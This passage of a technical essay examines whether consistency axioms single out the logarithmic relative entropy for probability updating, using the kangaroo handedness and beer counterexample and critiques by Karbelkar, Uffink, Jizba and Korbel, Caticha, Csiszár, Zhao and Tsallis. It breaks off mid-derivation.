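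For the logarithmic relative entropy, f′ is a logarithm plus a constant. Adding logarithms multiplies their arguments, so x(1/3 + x) = (1/3 − x)². The x² terms cancel, which gives x = 1/9.

For Hellinger, the condition is 1/√x + 1/√(1/3 + x) = 2/√(1/3 − x), which has the numerical solution x ≈ 0.122.

For the reversed relative entropy, the same equation without the square roots reduces to 4x² + x/3 − 1/9 = 0, whose positive root is x = (√17 − 1)/24 ≈ 0.130.

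| Measure | x | Left-handers who drink beer | Right-handers who drink beer | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-square | 0.083 | 25.0% | 37.5% | −0.125 |
| Logarithmic relative entropy | 0.111 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0 |
| Squared Hellinger | 0.122 | 36.5% | 31.7% | +0.048 |
| Reversed relative entropy | 0.130 | 39.0% | 30.5% | +0.086 |

So with no evidence linking handedness to beer drinking, someone who uses chi-square concludes that left-handed kangaroos tend to avoid beer, while someone who uses the Hellinger measure or the reversed relative entropy concludes that they are slightly fond of it.

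These correlations are small, but other totals give larger ones. The course notes *Assigning probabilities (II)* use a Scandinavian example in which 70% of people are blonde and 10% are left-handed. Maximising the sum of log p, which from a uniform prior is the same as minimising the reversed relative entropy, gives 0.053 for blonde left-handers instead of 0.07. Only 53% of left-handers are then blonde, against about 72% of right-handers. Chi-square does worse, since its equation gives 0.15, more than the total proportion of left-handers. The nearest admissible table therefore makes all left-handers blonde.

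The theft with four suspects has the same structure. Jeffrey conditioning on the two clues gives the right-handed man, d, a probability of 0.06. Updating with chi-square gives the four suspects probabilities of 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0, which rules out d even though neither clue does.

### Why the logarithm produces a product

Suppose the constraints fix only the row and column totals, and every cell stays positive. For any f-divergence, the table p nearest to the prior table q then has f′(p/q) equal to a row term plus a column term. In the logarithmic case, log(p/q) is such a sum, so p/q is a row factor times a column factor. If q is also a row factor times a column factor, then so is p, and the traits stay independent.

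In the rest of the power family, f′(r) is r^η/η plus a constant, where r stands for p/q. The condition on the four ratios is then

r₁₁^η + r₂₂^η = r₁₂^η + r₂₁^η.

Independence would also require r₁₁r₂₂ = r₁₂r₂₁. Two pairs of positive numbers with the same sum and the same product are the same pair, so r₁₁ would equal r₁₂ or r₂₁. The ratios would then be constant along the rows or along the columns, and one trait's total would stay at its prior value. So if the prior is independent and the information changes both traits' totals, every member of the family except the logarithmic one introduces a correlation.

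If the information makes both traits rarer than they were in the prior, members with positive η make the traits negatively correlated, and members with negative η make them positively correlated. When x increases slightly from its value in the independent table, the divergence changes at a rate proportional to (A₁^η − A₂^η)(B₁^η − B₂^η)/η, where A₁ and A₂ are the factors by which the information rescales the two rows, and B₁ and B₂ are those for the columns. If both traits have become rarer, the two brackets have the same sign, so the rate has the sign of η. The minimum is therefore below the independent value of x for positive η and above it for negative η.

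The uniform prior already assumes that half of all kangaroos drink beer. If that were the true fraction, updating would change only the probabilities for handedness, and every measure in the table would keep the traits independent. This is why Gull and Skilling (1999) say in *Quantified Maximum Entropy*, the manual for their image-reconstruction software, that no function except the entropy will "always" give the uncorrelated answer.

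### Rescaling rows and columns

We can find the logarithmic answer without calculus by setting the row totals with Jeffrey conditioning, then the column totals, and repeating until both are right. Statisticians call this iterated proportional fitting, and Diaconis and Zabell connect it with maximum entropy updating when they discuss revision on two partitions.

Each of the four cells starts at 1/4. Rescaling the rows gives 1/6 in both cells for left-handers and 1/3 in both cells for right-handers. The beer column now totals 1/2. Multiplying it by 2/3 and the other column by 4/3 gives 1/9 and 2/9 in the top row and 2/9 and 4/9 in the bottom row. The row totals are still correct, so one pass is enough.

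The scaling takes more passes to converge when the prior links the traits. For example, a prior might give 0.4 to kangaroos with both traits, 0.4 to those with neither, and 0.1 to each of the other types. The share with both traits is then 0.222 after one pass, 0.235 after two and 0.238 after three, and it converges to about 0.240. Each step multiplies a whole row or column by one number. These factors cancel in the odds ratio p₁₁p₂₂/(p₁₂p₂₁), so it stays at 16. The limit has the required totals, and p/q is still a row factor times a column factor, as the logarithmic minimum requires.

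The logarithmic measure preserves whatever odds ratio the prior has. Independence is the case where that ratio is 1, so the measure doesn't favour it over any other ratio. Other measures of association can still change. In this example, the correlation coefficient falls from 0.60 to about 0.58.

Updating with chi-square first on handedness and then on beer also gives 1/9, because each step is ordinary Jeffrey conditioning. The result is 1/12 only when both totals are used in a single update.

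### Is silence about a link evidence that there is none?

The calculations are correct, so the counterexample depends on whether 1/9 is the only reasonable answer. The blog post *entropy of kangaroos* (2013) defends 1/9 by symmetry. The unknown correlation could be positive or negative, so an arbitrary choice of direction has a 50% chance of being wrong, and we should choose neither. BenZvi similarly argues that the prior information favours neither direction.

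But the problem isn't symmetric between positive and negative correlations. The admissible values of x run from 0 to 1/3, and the traits are uncorrelated at 1/9, only a third of the way along. The totals allow correlations from −1/2 to 1. Someone who thinks all admissible values of x equally likely gives a positive correlation a probability of 2/3. The problem would be symmetric if each trait had a share of 1/2, because relabelling left as right would then turn every positive correlation into a negative one without changing the totals.

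*Deceptive updating and minimal information methods* (Gaifman and Vasudevan, 2012) explains that anyone with probabilities over possible proportions must set their present probability equal to the average of those proportions, weighted by how likely each one is. The average of x between 0 and 1/3 is 1/6, so the person described above must assign probability 1/6 to a kangaroo met at random being both left-handed and a beer drinker. This person therefore expects half of left-handed kangaroos to drink beer, and would break the rules of probability by assigning 1/9 instead.

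They need not have believed in a link from the start. Suppose that before hearing the totals they thought every division of the kangaroo population among the four types equally likely. Their probability for each type was then 1/4, as in the uniform prior q, and they could infer nothing about a single kangaroo's drinking from its handedness. Conditioning on the two totals leaves x evenly spread between 0 and 1/3, so ordinary Bayesian reasoning takes them from q to 1/6, the mean of that range.

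Other opinions about the population also average to q but give different answers. If the density over possible populations is proportional to the product of the four shares, the result is 1/7. If it is proportional to a very high power of that product, which expresses near-certainty that the four types are about equally common, the result approaches 0.130, the answer from the reversed relative entropy. This happens because the logarithm of the product is the sum of log p.

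Someone would also arrive at 1/9 if they believed that each kangaroo's type comes from its own fair draw among the four possibilities, independently of every other kangaroo. In a population of 900 with 300 left-handers and 300 beer drinkers, they would expect exactly 100 to have both traits, with a standard deviation of about 7. But this means they are already very confident that the traits are almost unrelated in the population. *Kangaroos, Foster's, and E.T. Jaynes* (Timm, 2025) describes how Jaynes ran into the same thing when he extended the problem. With many kangaroos, the simplest maximum entropy prior puts nearly all its probability on a narrow range of the unknown proportions. We may therefore have left out something we know, such as that kangaroos share genes and surroundings.

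Gull and Skilling argue that if 30% of all kangaroos are left-handed, the best estimate for Queensland is also 30%, unless we know more about Queensland's kangaroos. Timm found that in a 2015 study by Giljov and colleagues, 80% of the red kangaroos were left-handed, compared with 68% of the eastern greys. Any other trait that differs between the two species is likely to be correlated with handedness when we pool them. Someone who knows this, but doesn't know the direction of the correlation for a particular trait, has good reason to doubt that it is exactly zero. They may still use 1/9, which assumes no correlation, as a working estimate.

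None of this supports the rival measures. For the kangaroos, the power family's answer approaches 0 for very large positive η and 1/6 for very large negative η, but it lies strictly between them for every η, so no member gives 1/6. A person who favours 1/6 relies on a view about populations that neither chi-square nor Hellinger captures.

Ferro, Pos and Somazzi (2025), in *Generalized Maximum Entropy*, point out that having no information about an interaction is different from having no correlation. They are right, so the constraints do not require the independent answer of 1/9. They also suggest that when a generalised entropy such as Rényi's gives a correlated result from independent constraints, it reveals potential correlations between the systems. The kangaroo problem does not support this, because the same facts about kangaroos give a correlation of −0.125 at η = 1 and +0.086 at η =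 −1. A reason for choosing one index over another would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from knowledge of how strongly a physical system's parts interact.

### Keeping independence by default

Caticha has a better defence of 1/9 than symmetry. He accepts that the systems may be correlated through some unknown interaction, even without evidence of a correlation. But he argues that if the systems are independent in the prior and the new information doesn't bear on whether they are correlated, the prior is the only evidence available, and we have no reason to change our minds. The rival entropies, he says, create correlations "unwarranted by the information in the priors or the constraints". He says that preserving independence is a choice about how to design an updating method, and that consistency doesn't require it.

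The choice follows from his principle of minimal updating only if independence is the feature of the prior we should keep. Chi-square keeps a different feature, the probability that a kangaroo has both traits or neither. The prior assigns 1/4 to each of the four combinations of traits, so this probability starts at 1/2, and it stays there after the chi-square update (1/12 + 5/12). The logarithmic update raises it to 5/9. A defender of chi-square could call that change unwarranted, since nobody said anything about how often the traits match.

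*Kangaroos in Cambridge* argues that the other functions must bring in extra information, because their tables have lower entropy. But this argument measures information with entropy, which is one of the functions being compared. Under the logarithmic relative entropy, the 1/9 table is 0.113 from the prior and the 1/12 table is 0.121. Under chi-square, the distances are 0.235 and 0.222, so the 1/12 table adds less information by that measure.

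Caticha gives independence priority for a practical reason. Every scientific model leaves out most of the universe and assumes that what it leaves out doesn't matter, so a method of inference has to let us study one system without including all the others. This is a strong reason to care about independence, and more persuasive than any reason to care about how often two traits match. But it isn't enough to rule out the alternatives to logarithmic relative entropy. If information arrives about only one of two independent systems, every strictly convex f-divergence leaves the other system's probabilities unchanged and keeps the two independent, by the same Jensen argument that gives Jeffrey conditioning. The alternatives introduce a correlation only when information arrives about both systems. To exclude them, Caticha has to assume independence by default in that case too, as his formal criterion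 does.

How reasonable the extension is depends on why the prior treated the traits as independent. A biologist may have assigned a probability of one quarter to each of the four combinations because she knows that unrelated causes determine handedness and taste in beer. She should answer 1/9, and a measure that gives 1/12 or 0.130 loses that information. A defender of the rival measures can reply that she should state her knowledge as a constraint. Only one table has the right totals and makes the traits independent, so every measure would then give 1/9. In the axiomatic debate, the strong and weak independence requirements differ on whether a rule should need this added constraint.

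Someone else may have assigned 1/4 to each of the four combinations because he knew nothing about kangaroos. His prior q is identical to the biologist's, so any minimum-divergence rule must give them both the same answer, although he may have good reason to prefer 1/6. The kangaroo problem rules out the rival measures for anyone who accepts that independence in q should be preserved by default, whatever the reason for it. A person who rejects that premise can use a rival measure here without breaking any law of probability, but still needs a reason to believe the particular correlation it produces.

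## Do consistency axioms single out the logarithmic measure?

Keeping independence by default would be better justified if it followed from a more basic principle, such as the requirement that two correct ways of doing a calculation give the same answer. Shore and Johnson tried to show this with their axioms. They concluded that any rule that satisfies the axioms and updates by minimising a function of prior and posterior must use the logarithmic relative entropy, or a function that ranks distributions in the same order.

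### The four axioms

Let q∘I stand for the posterior that a rule returns from prior q and information I. Shore and Johnson's axioms are then as follows.

1. Uniqueness: q∘I is a single distribution.
2. Invariance: the choice of labels or coordinates makes no difference. If Γ translates distributions and constraints into a new description, (Γq)∘(ΓI) = Γ(q∘I).
3. System independence: if q₁ and q₂ are the priors for two systems, I₁ concerns only the first and I₂ only the second, then (q₁q₂)∘(I₁ and I₂) = (q₁∘I₁)(q₂∘I₂).
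4. Subset independence: suppose the information gives each cell of a partition a new total, and I_k says something about the relative probabilities inside cell k. The posterior within cell k is then the one we would get by conditioning the prior on that cell and updating on I_k alone.

Subset independence extends Jeffrey conditioning to cases where we also learn something about the distribution within a cell, such as the average of a quantity there. It requires that the update within the cell not depend on the cell's total probability or on anything outside the cell.

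### What each axiom removes

The uniqueness axiom rules out measures that can leave several distributions tied for the minimum, such as total variation. It does not require the entropy formula to be concave, although Oikonomou and Bagci take it to. With three or more outcomes, Rényi's entropy at index 2 is not concave, yet it has the same single maximum as Tsallis's entropy, which is concave.

Subset independence turns the measure into a sum over outcomes. Jizba and Korbel (2018), in *Maximum Entropy Principle in statistical inference*, give a proof for entropies without a prior, and the idea carries over. Let h_i be the rate at which the measure changes as outcome i gains probability. Suppose the information fixes the average of a quantity v within a cell. At the minimum, h_i is a straight-line function of v_i across the cell, so for any three of its outcomes

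(h_i − h_j)/(h_k − h_j) = (v_i − v_j)/(v_k − v_j).

The posterior inside the cell doesn't depend on anything outside it, so the ratio on the left can depend only on the probabilities of i, j and k. If we fix the probabilities of two reference outcomes, r and s, the ratio (h_i − h_r)/(h_s − h_r) depends on outcome i alone. So each h_i is a function of that outcome's own prior and posterior, multiplied by a common factor and shifted by a common amount. A measure whose slopes have this form is an increasing function of a sum Σ g(p_i, q_i), so it selects the same nearest distribution as the sum does.

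Invariance then makes each term depend on the ratio p/q. For a continuous quantity, the sum is an integral of g(p(x), q(x)). Stretching the scale near x by a factor k divides both densities by k and multiplies the length of the interval by k. The answer stays the same only if k g(p/k, q/k) equals g(p, q), apart from terms that don't affect the ranking. Setting k = q gives q g(p/q, 1), which is the f-divergence form q f(p/q). Holmes met the discrete version of this when he split Ms T's case by the price of the pound. Squared Euclidean distance fails because stretching the scale divides ∫(p − q)² by k.

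System independence chooses the function f. Suppose the information fixes the whole posterior of each system. At the minimum of an f-divergence, f′(p/q) is a row term plus a column term. The axiom says that the joint posterior is a product, so p/q in each cell is the first system's ratio x times the second system's ratio y. Hence

f′(xy) = a(x) + b(y)

for all positive x and y. Only a logarithm turns products into sums like this, so f′(x) is c log x plus a constant, and f(x) is c x log x plus a linear term. The linear term adds the same amount for every candidate, because probabilities total 1, and convexity makes c positive. That leaves the logarithmic relative entropy.

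### The gap that Karbelkar and Uffink found

The proof is valid for the axioms as equations, but a dispute began over whether the third equation expresses only consistency. Karbelkar (1986), in *On the axiomatic approach to the maximum entropy principle of inference*, argued that consistency alone permits a wider class, essentially Σ p(p/q)^s, which includes the logarithmic form as a special case. Uffink (1997, first published in a journal in 1995), in *Can the maximum entropy principle be explained as a consistency requirement?*, went further, arguing that the published uniqueness proofs are flawed or rest on unreasonably strong assumptions, and that maximising Rényi entropies also satisfies the reasonable part of the requirements.

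Under the third axiom, it should not matter whether we treat independent information about independent systems separately or together. When we treat the systems separately, we never consider a correlation between them. If we know that they are independent, we should use the same knowledge when we treat them together, by comparing only joint distributions of the form p₁p₂. Caticha and Giffin adopt this weak independence requirement in place of an earlier, strong one, which covered systems that we merely believe to be independent and required the rule itself to return a product.

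Every member of the power family satisfies the weak requirement. For product distributions the sum inside the measure factorises:

Σ (p₁p₂)^(η+1) (q₁q₂)^(−η) = [Σ p₁^(η+1) q₁^(−η)] × [Σ p₂^(η+1) q₂^(−η)].

Both factors are positive. If η(η+1) is positive, minimising the divergence means minimising the product, which we do by minimising each factor. If η lies between −1 and 0, the sign reverses and we maximise each factor. Either way, the joint problem separates into the two original ones. The cases η = 0 and η = −1 give sums of two divergences, which also separate.

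The Hellinger measure therefore passes. Its factors are the two sums Σ √(pq), and the best product distribution maximizes each of them. In the earlier example with values 1, 2 and 3, whose mean had to rise from 1.7 to 2.2, the Hellinger posterior was (0.258, 0.284, 0.458). That posterior stays the same if we update a coin at the same time and impose independence, whatever we learn about the coin.

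Karbelkar also suggested that we can regard the prior density as a geometric factor that describes the coordinate system. On that view, a prior in product form need not express a belief that two systems are unrelated, so there is less reason to require an updating rule to preserve the product. The biologist who assigned equal probabilities to the kangaroos because she knew the causes were unrelated would reject this view of her prior.

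### Why nothing outside the power family survives

Karbelkar showed that members of the power family pass the weak requirement and conjectured that nothing else does. Caticha and Giffin proved the conjecture, using a function with the opposite sign from the one used here. In this notation, x is the ratio p₁/q₁ for an outcome of the first system and y is the ratio p₂/q₂ for an outcome of the second.

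1. Take the first system alone and fix the mean of a quantity v. The minimum satisfies f′(x) = λv + μ, where λ and μ are constants.

2. Now treat the systems together, with independence imposed, and suppose the information fixes p₂ completely. The sum of p₂ f′(xy) over the outcomes of the second system must again be a straight-line function of v, with constants that may depend on p₂.

3. The weak requirement says that the same p₁ must solve both problems, whatever p₂ is. Changing p₂ slightly and using step 1 to eliminate v gives

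 f′(xy) + xy f″(xy) = A(y) f′(x) + B(y),

 where A and B are unknown functions of y.

4. Setting y = 1 turns this into x f″(x) = η f′(x) + κ, where η stands for A(1) − 1 and κ for B(1).

5. Differentiating once more gives x f‴(x) = (η − 1) f″(x), so f″(x) is proportional to x^(η−1).

This is the second derivative of the function that defines the power family, and f″ determines an f-divergence completely, because constants and linear terms don't affect the ranking. (Caticha and Giffin also work out A and B and misprint one constant, c, which should be b(b − 1)/a in their notation. The result doesn't depend on it.)

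One measure outside the family is the logarithmic relative entropy plus half the chi-square divergence. It is a strictly convex f-divergence, so it reproduces Bayesian and Jeffrey conditioning. For the quantity with mean 2.2, it gives probabilities of (0.228, 0.344, 0.428). If we also learn that an unrelated fair die has landed on six, and we update the quantity and the die together, the quantity's probabilities become (0.217, 0.366, 0.417). The measure fails because the die's result changes the probabilities of a quantity unrelated to it. Failing to impose independence doesn't explain the change, because once the die's result is certain, every candidate distribution is a product.

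This example also violates subset independence, since "the die landed on six" is a cell whose total rises from 1/6 to 1. If a cell's total changes by a factor c, the axiom requires f′(cx) to be a straight-line function of f′(x), so that the constraint inside the cell has the same solution as before. Differentiating gives c f″(cx) = A(c) f″(x), and the only continuous solutions have f″ proportional to a power of x. Uniqueness, invariance and subset independence therefore reduce the candidates to the power family. Jizba and Korbel credit this narrowing to system independence, but subset independence, Shore and Johnson's fourth axiom, is enough by itself to produce it, provided it covers information inside cells. System independence is then needed only to determine the value of η.

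### Uffink's theorem restated

Jizba and Korbel restate Uffink's result as a theorem about entropies without a prior. A maximum entropy rule satisfies the Shore–Johnson axioms, in their reading, exactly when it is equivalent to maximising

(Σ p^α)^(1/(1−α)), with α > 0.

The class includes the Rényi and Tsallis entropies, with Shannon's as the limit at α = 1. They say we must add an axiom, which they call strong system independence, to recover Shannon's entropy alone. This axiom lets us describe disjoint subsystems with independent distributions. Ferro and colleagues call the class the Uffink–Jizba–Korbel family and object that real, strongly correlated systems often violate the added axiom.

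The restriction to positive α comes from a fifth axiom, maximality, which requires the answer to be uniform when there is no information. Jizba and Korbel's *Comment on “Rényi entropy yields artificial biases not in the data”* (2019) acknowledges that this axiom was not in Shore and Johnson's original list. The axiom also excludes less than they claim. Their example of a formula that fails it is the Burg entropy, Σ log p, but that formula has its maximum at the uniform distribution. For two outcomes it is about −1.39 at (0.5, 0.5) and −2.41 at (0.9, 0.1). At negative α, their expression has a minimum at the uniform distribution, so its negative has a maximum there. In the power family, the factor η(η+1) corrects the sign. The reversed relative entropy, which corresponds to Burg's formula, therefore satisfies both maximality and the weak requirement. Uniqueness is a better reason to exclude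 this measure, because it gives no posterior when the information rules out an outcome.

*When Shannon and Khinchin meet Shore and Johnson* (Jizba and Korbel, 2019) derives the same class from axioms about information. Shannon's entropy follows from the four Shannon-Khinchin axioms: continuity, a maximum at the uniform distribution, no effect from adding an impossible outcome, and a rule for combining entropies. Under that last rule, the uncertainty about A and B together is the uncertainty about B plus the average uncertainty about A once B is known. Jizba and Korbel replace the plus sign with a more general operation and allow a more general average. They match their rule for averaging conditional entropies to subset independence, and their rule for combining independent variables to system independence.

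This match supports the wider class less than it seems to. Their combination rule for independent variables gives the entropy of a joint distribution that is already a product, but it doesn't determine whether someone who starts with a product prior and learns about both systems should end with a product. The proof also covers fewer cases than the theorem states, because at one step it replaces a general homogeneous function (one that doubles when all its inputs double) with a product of powers, under assumptions they describe as mildly restrictive.

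*Learn your entropy from informative data* (2025) proposes another way to narrow the family, by adding the axiom that a completely uniform distribution must give no information about the value of an entropy's parameter. Within the Uffink–Jizba–Korbel family, only Rényi's entropy satisfies this axiom. But at a given index, every formula in the family already produces the same posterior. The axiom selects a scale for the entropy but does not determine the index. The scale matters when someone uses data to estimate the index.

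### Which reading do Shore and Johnson support?

Jizba and Korbel say that Shore and Johnson's proof "goes well beyond" their axiom because it assumes that the joint posterior is a product. This criticism is fair for the verbal version of the axiom but wrong for the formal one. The third equation sets the posterior given I₁ and I₂ equal to a product, although that information does not include independence. The equation therefore already requires the joint posterior to be a product, and the proof assumes nothing more. Uffink's complaint about strong assumptions does apply to this requirement.

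The claim that Shore and Johnson's words, without the product, lead to the wider class also has problems. Jizba and Korbel present a proof meant to avoid the factorisation. Near the end, they compare a condition on g′(p_ij), where p_ij is the joint posterior, with one on g′(u_i)g′(v_j), where u and v are the separate posteriors, and conclude that g′(u_i v_j) = g′(u_i)g′(v_j). That step assumes the factorisation, because it replaces p_ij with u_i v_j. The theorem holds if we impose independence as a constraint, as in Caticha and Giffin's version, but not if we leave the joint posterior free.

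Leaving it free gives a third reading of the axiom, in which we update both systems together, impose nothing about independence, and require only that each system ends up with the probabilities it would have had alone. The joint posterior could still contain a correlation. The Hellinger measure fails even this seemingly modest requirement. For example, we can add to the earlier quantity with mean 2.2 an unrelated coin whose probability of heads falls from 0.9 to 0.5. The Hellinger update gives the values 1, 2 and 3 probabilities of (0.258, 0.284, 0.458) when the quantity is updated alone, but (0.265, 0.269, 0.465) when it is updated jointly with the coin.

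Every member of the power family with η other than 0 can fail in this way. Its joint update multiplies the prior by (x + y)^(1/η), where x is a linear function of the quantity and y depends on the coin. For the coin to leave the quantity's update unchanged, averaging over the coin must produce another linear function raised to the power 1/η. This happens for every constraint only at η = 1, the chi-square case. Even chi-square fails once a probability reaches zero, as one does in this example. Including the coin changes the chi-square probabilities for the quantity from (0.213, 0.374, 0.413) to (0.219, 0.362, 0.419). The logarithmic measure gives (0.244, 0.312, 0.444) with or without the coin.

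| Measure | Independence imposed | Only each system's own probabilities must agree | Rule must return a product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic relative entropy | passes | passes | passes |
| Squared Hellinger | passes | fails | fails |
| Reversed relative entropy | passes | fails | fails |
| Chi-square | passes | fails if a probability reaches zero | fails |
| Logarithmic plus half chi-square | fails | fails | fails |
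| Squared Euclidean | fails | fails | fails |

The middle column is the most useful to a defender of the logarithmic measure. Someone may doubt that they should assume two quantities are independent just because they have no information about a link, and still think that news about a coin should not change their view of an unrelated quantity. Within the power family, only the logarithmic measure satisfies this weaker premise, and independence by default then follows. The logicians Jeff Paris and Alena Vencovská used a requirement of this kind, the principle of irrelevant information, in their 1990 uniqueness theorem. In *Common sense and maximum entropy*, Paris (1998) argued that a single common-sense principle suffices within what he calls a rather narrow context.

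A defender of Hellinger can again ask us to state independence as a constraint, but we would then have to list every unrelated system in the calculation and declare each one independent. Someone who isn't sure that the coin is unrelated may even welcome the change, but they would still have to explain why news about the coin affects our probabilities for the quantity only when we also get news about the quantity.

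Jizba and Korbel give a physical reason for rejecting strong independence. In strongly correlated systems, the number of accessible joint states may be smaller than the product of the numbers of states accessible to each part. But if some combinations are impossible, a uniform prior over the possible ones is not a product of two separate priors. Shore and Johnson's third axiom then does not apply, and the logarithmic measure will generally give a correlated posterior because the prior was correlated. Their argument therefore does not show that the axiom is false in the cases it covers.

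### Dimitrov's objections

In *On Shannon-Jaynes Entropy and Fisher Information*, the physicist Vesselin Dimitrov criticizes several of the uniqueness proofs. He says that Shore and Johnson show that two functions, F and H, have the same minimum, and then require F to be additive when they should also have considered H. He thinks this is why they missed the Rényi measures. But their third axiom is about posteriors, and F and H give the same posterior, so neither function has to be additive. The Rényi divergence is additive at every index but still links handedness to beer drinking in the kangaroo problem, so it fails the axiom however we write it.

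He also faults Shannon's derivation of −Σ p log p, arguing that Shannon overlooked that the logarithm might have a different base for each outcome, which would introduce weights that behave like a prior. Shannon's axioms rule this out. His function takes only the probabilities as input, so it can't distinguish between equally likely outcomes. His grouping rule makes the uncertainty of s^m equally likely outcomes m times that of s equally likely outcomes. Combined with the requirement that uncertainty grow with the number of outcomes, this gives K log n, with one constant K for every n. The same K then applies to unequal probabilities.

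In his own argument for the logarithm, Dimitrov starts from the Rényi family and imagines two researchers who share a prior over x and y. One measures the average of a function of x, the other measures the average of a function of y, and each updates first on their own result and then on the other's. A third person updates on both results together. Dimitrov requires all three to agree. Updating multiplies the prior by a function F of the measured quantity, so agreement requires F(z₁ + z₂) = F(z₁)F(z₂). F must therefore be an exponential, which is the form the logarithmic measure produces.

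If the prior treats x and y as independent, Dimitrov's test is the strong requirement in another form. Under any strictly convex f-divergence, updating on one variable at a time keeps the distribution a product, so the third person's joint update can agree only if it is also a product. If the prior links x and y, the logarithmic measure fails the test too. With the correlated prior for the kangaroos, updating on handedness and then on beer rescales the distribution only once for each constraint, which is not enough to reach the joint answer. The second update also lowers the share of left-handers from 0.333 to 0.296, so the first constraint no longer holds. Dimitrov concedes that agreement generally fails when the researchers measure different functions of the same variable, but the same problem arises when they measure different variables that the prior links.

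Dimitrov reaches a different conclusion in a second work, *Critical Analysis of Some Entropy Characterizations*. He extends the charge of logical or technical flaws to Paris and Vencovská's theorem and also criticises Karbelkar's and Uffink's objections. He nevertheless accepts Karbelkar and Uffink's result that reasonable requirements leave the whole class of Rényi relative entropies. His two conclusions can both hold only if the researchers' agreement counts as more than a reasonable requirement.

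### Csiszár's projection rules

Imre Csiszár derived the logarithmic measure without an axiom about independent systems, an approach that Csiszár (2008) surveys alongside other characterisations of entropy. He defines an inference rule as one that takes a prior and a set of linear constraints and selects one of the distributions that satisfy them. A few basic conditions, including a form of locality, imply that the rule minimises a sum over outcomes. If the rule must also preserve the ratio of two outcomes' probabilities when the information fixes only their combined probability, the measure must be an f-divergence.

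Transitivity leads to the Bregman divergences instead. Suppose J contains all the information in I and something more. A transitive rule gives the same posterior whether we update on J directly or on I first and then on J:

q∘J = (q∘I)∘J.

Someone who requires both transitivity and fixed ratios is left with the logarithmic relative entropy. (The reversed measure isn't transitive in this sense.)

The kangaroo example illustrates the two postulates when I gives the share of left-handers and J gives the share with each trait. Chi-square isn't transitive, since updating directly on J puts the share with both traits at 1/12, while updating on I first puts it at 1/9. Squared Euclidean distance is transitive and gives 1/12 by either route, but it doesn't preserve ratios. The logarithmic measure gives 1/9 by either route.

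For an f-divergence, transitivity implies strong independence. If we start with an independent prior and learn about the first system, the Jensen argument shows that the result is still a product and the second system hasn't changed. We then learn about the second system, with the first constraint still in force. The nearest distribution under the second constraint alone is again a product that leaves the first system as it was, so it satisfies both constraints and is the nearest under both. By transitivity, updating on both constraints at once must give the same product. Csiszár's route thus replaces a premise about unrelated systems with one about partial information, namely that learning some of the facts early should not change the final result. I is still part of J here, unlike in Dimitrov's test, where the second step can undo the first. Transitivity deserves the name "consistency"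 more than the strong requirement does, because a user of chi-square who rejects transitivity must accept two answers from the same prior and the same total information.

### Zhao's route leads to the reversed measure

In *Pseudo-Bayesian updating*, the economist Chen Zhao considers only information that one event is at least as likely as another. Zhao replaces independence with exchangeability, which requires that the order of learning two orthogonal statements of this kind make no difference. Roughly, two statements are orthogonal if they neither reinforce nor contradict each other. For example, one may compare two events that both lie inside one of the events that the other compares.

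Three further axioms complete the list. Under Stationarity, a person who already believes a statement doesn't change their mind on hearing it. Reduction lets them ignore the overlap between the two events. Conservatism requires them to move only enough probability to make the events equally likely. Zhao proves that together the axioms are equivalent to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

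The direction of that divergence affects the result. In Zhao's example, someone believes a die is fair and then learns that a one is at least as likely as the event "three, four or five". The rule gives the six faces probabilities of 1/3, 1/6, 1/9, 1/9, 1/9 and 1/6. The two events being compared started at 1/6 and 1/2, and both end at their ordinary average, 1/3. These probabilities minimise the reversed relative entropy, Σ q log(q/p). Minimising the logarithmic relative entropy, Σ p log(p/q), instead gives about 0.317, 0.183, 0.106, 0.106, 0.106 and 0.183. This update replaces the probabilities of the two events with their geometric mean, √(1/6 × 1/2), then rescales everything to total 1, so two and six, the faces outside the comparison, gain probability.

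Exchangeability is the axiom that the logarithmic measure violates. Suppose we add the statement that a three is at least as likely as "four or five", which compares events within one side of the original comparison. If we update on the original statement and then on this one, the probability of a one is 0.323, but in the opposite order it is 0.314. The reversed measure gives 1/3 in both orders, because making a three and "four or five" equally likely doesn't change their combined probability.

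So Zhao's theorem doesn't support the logarithmic measure, although the name "Kullback–Leibler" could easily suggest that it does. It supports the measure that Dominiak and colleagues also reached from an axiom about comparisons, and that Caticha reached from the case of correlated systems that turn out to be independent. The theorem covers only comparative statements, and its premise that such statements should commute is disputable, particularly since the second can alter the balance that the first established. Still, Exchangeability has about as much claim as transitivity to express consistency, and the two select different measures.

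## Do Tsallis and Rényi entropies add bias that the data do not support?

Physicists have argued about the independence axiom mainly because of the entropy (Σ p^α − 1)/(1 − α), which Tsallis proposed in 1988 for systems whose parts interact strongly. His critics say that maximising it introduces correlations that the data do not support.

### Why Tsallis changed the formula

In thermodynamics, two litres of water have twice the entropy of one. Physicists call a quantity extensive if it grows in proportion to the size of the system. If a system of N parts has W equally likely states, its Shannon entropy is log W, which is proportional to N when each new part multiplies W by a fixed factor. For example, each coin added to a row doubles the number of ways the row can land.

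Tsallis (2015), in *Conceptual Inadequacy of the Shore and Johnson Axioms*, considers systems where correlations rule out almost all of these combinations, so that W grows only as a power of N. Ferro and colleagues describe a simple case, a row of N bits in which the value changes a fixed number of times. With two changes there are (N − 1)(N − 2) possible rows, roughly N². Going from 10 bits to 100 raises log W only from 4.3 to 9.2, while Tsallis's entropy with α = 1/2 rises from 15 to 195, nearly in proportion to N at large sizes. In general, if W grows like N^ρ, the index that makes his entropy extensive is α = 1 − 1/ρ.

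Maximising Tsallis's entropy also produces distributions of a different shape from those that Shannon's gives. Suppose x can be any positive number and we know only that its mean is 1. Shannon's entropy gives the exponential density e^(−x), while Tsallis's with α = 2/3 gives 2/(1 + x)³, which falls off as a power of x. The chance that x exceeds 10 is 0.0045% under the first and 0.83% under the second. Tsallis lists many systems that researchers have described with his theory, including cold atoms in lattices of laser light, dusty plasmas and the particles from collisions at the Large Hadron Collider.

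### The coupling between unlinked systems

Shore and Johnson's proof requires the probabilities of unlinked systems to multiply, which leads to the logarithm. In *Nonadditive Entropies Yield Probability Distributions with Biases not Warranted by the Data*, Pressé, Ghosh and colleagues (2013) reverse the proof. They start from Tsallis's formula and ask how the probabilities of such systems would have to combine. They leave out the prior, which is equivalent to using a uniform one.

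1. Take two systems and measure one average in each, with no data that link them. If the entropy is a sum, Σ f(p), then at the maximum f′(p_ij) is a term for state i of the first system plus a term for state j of the second.

2. For Tsallis's formula, f′ is proportional to p^(α−1), so p_ij^(α−1) must be a sum of two terms. Let u and v be the distributions of the separate systems. Pressé and colleagues choose the terms so that the product rule, p_ij = u_i v_j, returns as α approaches 1:

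   p_ij = (u_i^(α−1) + v_j^(α−1) − 1)^(1/(α−1)).

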